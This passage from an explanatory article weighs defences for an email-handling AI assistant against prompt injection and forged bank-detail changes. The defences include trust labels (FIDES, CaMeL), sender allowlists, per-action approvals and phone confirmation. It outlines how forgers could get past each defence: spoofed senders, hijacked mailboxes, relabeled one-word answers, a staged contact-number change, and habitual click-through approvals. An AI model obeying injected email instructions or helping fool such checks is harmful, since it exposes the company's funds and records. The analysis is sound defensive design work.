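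These labels have started to appear in products. Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in the Copilot command-line agent.

### Where the first label comes from

FIDES's guarantee depends on labels that an attacker can't manipulate. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a similar system, leaves the initial labels to a policy that someone writes in advance. If Northmill's policy labels an email "trusted" because its From line contains Hale's address, the spoofing problem comes back. It may also be harder to notice, because the software would copy the false label to every summary of the email, and each later check would pass.

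Costa and colleagues point out that a mail server can authenticate sender addresses with DMARC, but they didn't rely on this in their tests. They marked every field that an AgentDojo attack targeted as untrusted, whoever had supposedly written it. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore doesn't show how well labels based on the sender would work. For Northmill, the choice looks like this:

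| When an email counts as trusted | What a forger needs |
|---|---|
| The From line contains Hale's address | Her address |
| The same, and DMARC passes | A way to send with Northmill's authorisation, such as her hijacked mailbox |
| Never | Some other way to get the request approved |

The second rule is much better than the first, but it still treats everything in the email as Hale's words, including text she quotes from a stranger. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes labelling content with its verified source. For an email, a label such as "sent with northmill.example's authorisation" would be more accurate than "trusted". The policy could then specify how much weight the label carries for each action.

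A forged address does less damage to the reader labels. Costa and colleagues suggest taking an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. A forger could add a name to the list for their own email. But when the software combines that email with Northmill's salary file, it keeps only the readers on both lists, so the forgery can't give anyone new access to the file.

Labels based on where text is stored can also be wrong. GitHub's connector for agents labels issues from private repositories as trusted. If a company turned customers' emails into issues in a private repository, a stranger's text would get that label too.

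Developers sometimes deliberately relabel untrusted data as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent that sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category in its reply. FIDES can likewise allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email to affect an action, because one word leaves no room for an injected instruction. Relabeling is reasonable when the agent is choosing between "invoice" and "question". But if the question is whether Hale approved the new bank details, a forger needs only a "yes" to succeed, not an injected instruction.

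### What the stricter designs cost

Policy checks also block legitimate tasks. An ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks when not under attack, and FIDES with its checks on completed 52.5%. Many of these tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy was designed to prevent. Accounts departments routinely do the same when they pay invoices, which are requests for money written by people outside the company.

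CaMeL has a similar drawback. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The fall was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the program had to be complete before the agent saw any data. For example, if an invoice mentioned an unexpected second order, a CaMeL agent couldn't add a step to look it up.

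In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparing these designs with an agent that can take any action. In practice, companies often make such an agent get a person's approval before any consequential action, so the researchers counted approvals. Using the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that asked every time needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed. FIDES, which asked only when a check failed, needed 18.8. When nobody was available to give approval, the first agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans, completed 59.1%.

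By this measure FIDES saves work, but Hale's emailed request would still need a person's approval, so she would have to wait even though her request is genuine.

### Confirming the change outside the email

Northmill can also take the tool for changing bank details away from the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limiting an agent to the actions and data it strictly needs. The assistant could instead draft the change for a clerk to approve. The worst a forger could then do with the supplier records is create a false draft. The clerk would have to decide whether the request is genuine, and would need better evidence than the email.

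An authenticated session provides some evidence of who is acting, as it does for customers' support requests. Hale signs in to the accounts system and enters the change there instead of emailing it. *Kairos* similarly distinguishes addresses by where the agent found them. The agent may send public data to an address named in the user's task, but it has to wait if the address came from an email.

A login shows that Hale made the request, but not that the new account belongs to Kestrel. She may have copied the account number from a forged email that seemed to come from Kestrel. If so, the payment will go to a thief even though Hale really did make the request.

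Northmill should therefore confirm the change by calling Kestrel at a phone number that was in the supplier record before the email arrived. If the clerk calls the number in the email, the forger answers and confirms the change. An agent can make the same mistake. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, an agent finds Bob's email address in chat messages and sends an email to it. Their system labels that address as untrusted, and a policy can block anything sent to it.

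The number on file needs protection too. A forger could first send a harmless-looking notice that Kestrel has a new phone number, then ask Northmill a month later to change the bank details. Northmill should confirm changes to contact details as carefully as changes to bank details, using the old number.

Confirmation also fails when people approve by habit. Microsoft writes that constant requests for approval erode vigilance, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may passively click through them. Kolluri and colleagues' security results assume that a person would spot and stop a malicious action, so they don't measure this risk.

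If someone had to confirm all 1,000 of Hale's genuine requests and the one forgery, at five minutes each, it would take about 83 hours a year, and 1,000 of the 1,001 answers would be "yes". If only 40 of the genuine requests changed bank details, confirming those and the forgery would take less than three and a half hours, and the person would have more reason to pay attention.

Prudentia can reduce interruptions by asking the user to vouch for a whole email. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve it once instead of ten times. But if the email is forged, one careless approval allows all ten actions.

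*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact action. The approval lets a blocked call go ahead, but the agent can't reuse it or change the call afterwards. In 1,320 test runs with these protections, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. For a change to bank account details, the person approving should see the old account number, the new one and where the new one came from. The approval also has to come through a separate channel, or an impostor could give it, as in the ServiceNow attack.

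For the finance director's request, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the attacker can still do | Main cost | What happens to Hale's genuine email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope that the model reads | Change the details if the model ignores the label | Little | Usually goes through at once |
| CaMeL or FIDES, with all email untrusted | Supply false values, such as an invoice total | Tasks that depend on what an email says may fail | Waits for approval |
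| Assistant can only draft changes | Create a false draft | The clerk's time | Waits for the clerk |
| Hale signs in to make the change | Try to persuade Hale to make it | She can't just send an email | She has to enter the request again |
| Call to Kestrel's number on file | Waste a phone call | Staff time for every change | Waits until Kestrel answers |

The delay usually does little harm because suppliers rarely change banks and Kestrel's old account probably still works. An emailed request to release an urgent payment would be harder to delay, which is why forgers often claim to be in a hurry.

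### The case for keeping sender lists

The Frontier Model Forum's trusted-sender rule can still be useful as one layer among several. A list is easy to set up, and the agent can't follow an injected instruction in an email it never opens. If Northmill's list held 200 suppliers and required a DMARC pass, a stranger with a rented server could no longer reach the assistant just by writing to it. They would need to take over a listed mailbox, get a listed sender to pass on their text or find some other way through the checks, and many attackers would choose an easier target instead.

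Microsoft's May post criticises homemade allowlists for being non-deterministic and failing silently. The first criticism is too broad, because a list enforced by ordinary code gives the same answer every time. The second is fair, since code that checks only the From line will admit a forgery without any sign that something is wrong.

The effect of such a failure depends on what the list is for. If the list only controls whose email the assistant reads, a forger who gets past it faces the same checks as any other sender. If it also lets listed senders change bank details, the forger can do that too. A list of approved recipients is stronger still, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the incoming text. Even if every claim in an email were false, the assistant couldn't send Northmill's records to an address not on the list.

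A sender list also holds up messages from honest people. A new supplier's first invoice would sit unread until someone added the supplier to the list. If Hale couldn't get into her work account and wrote from her personal address, that message would sit unread too.
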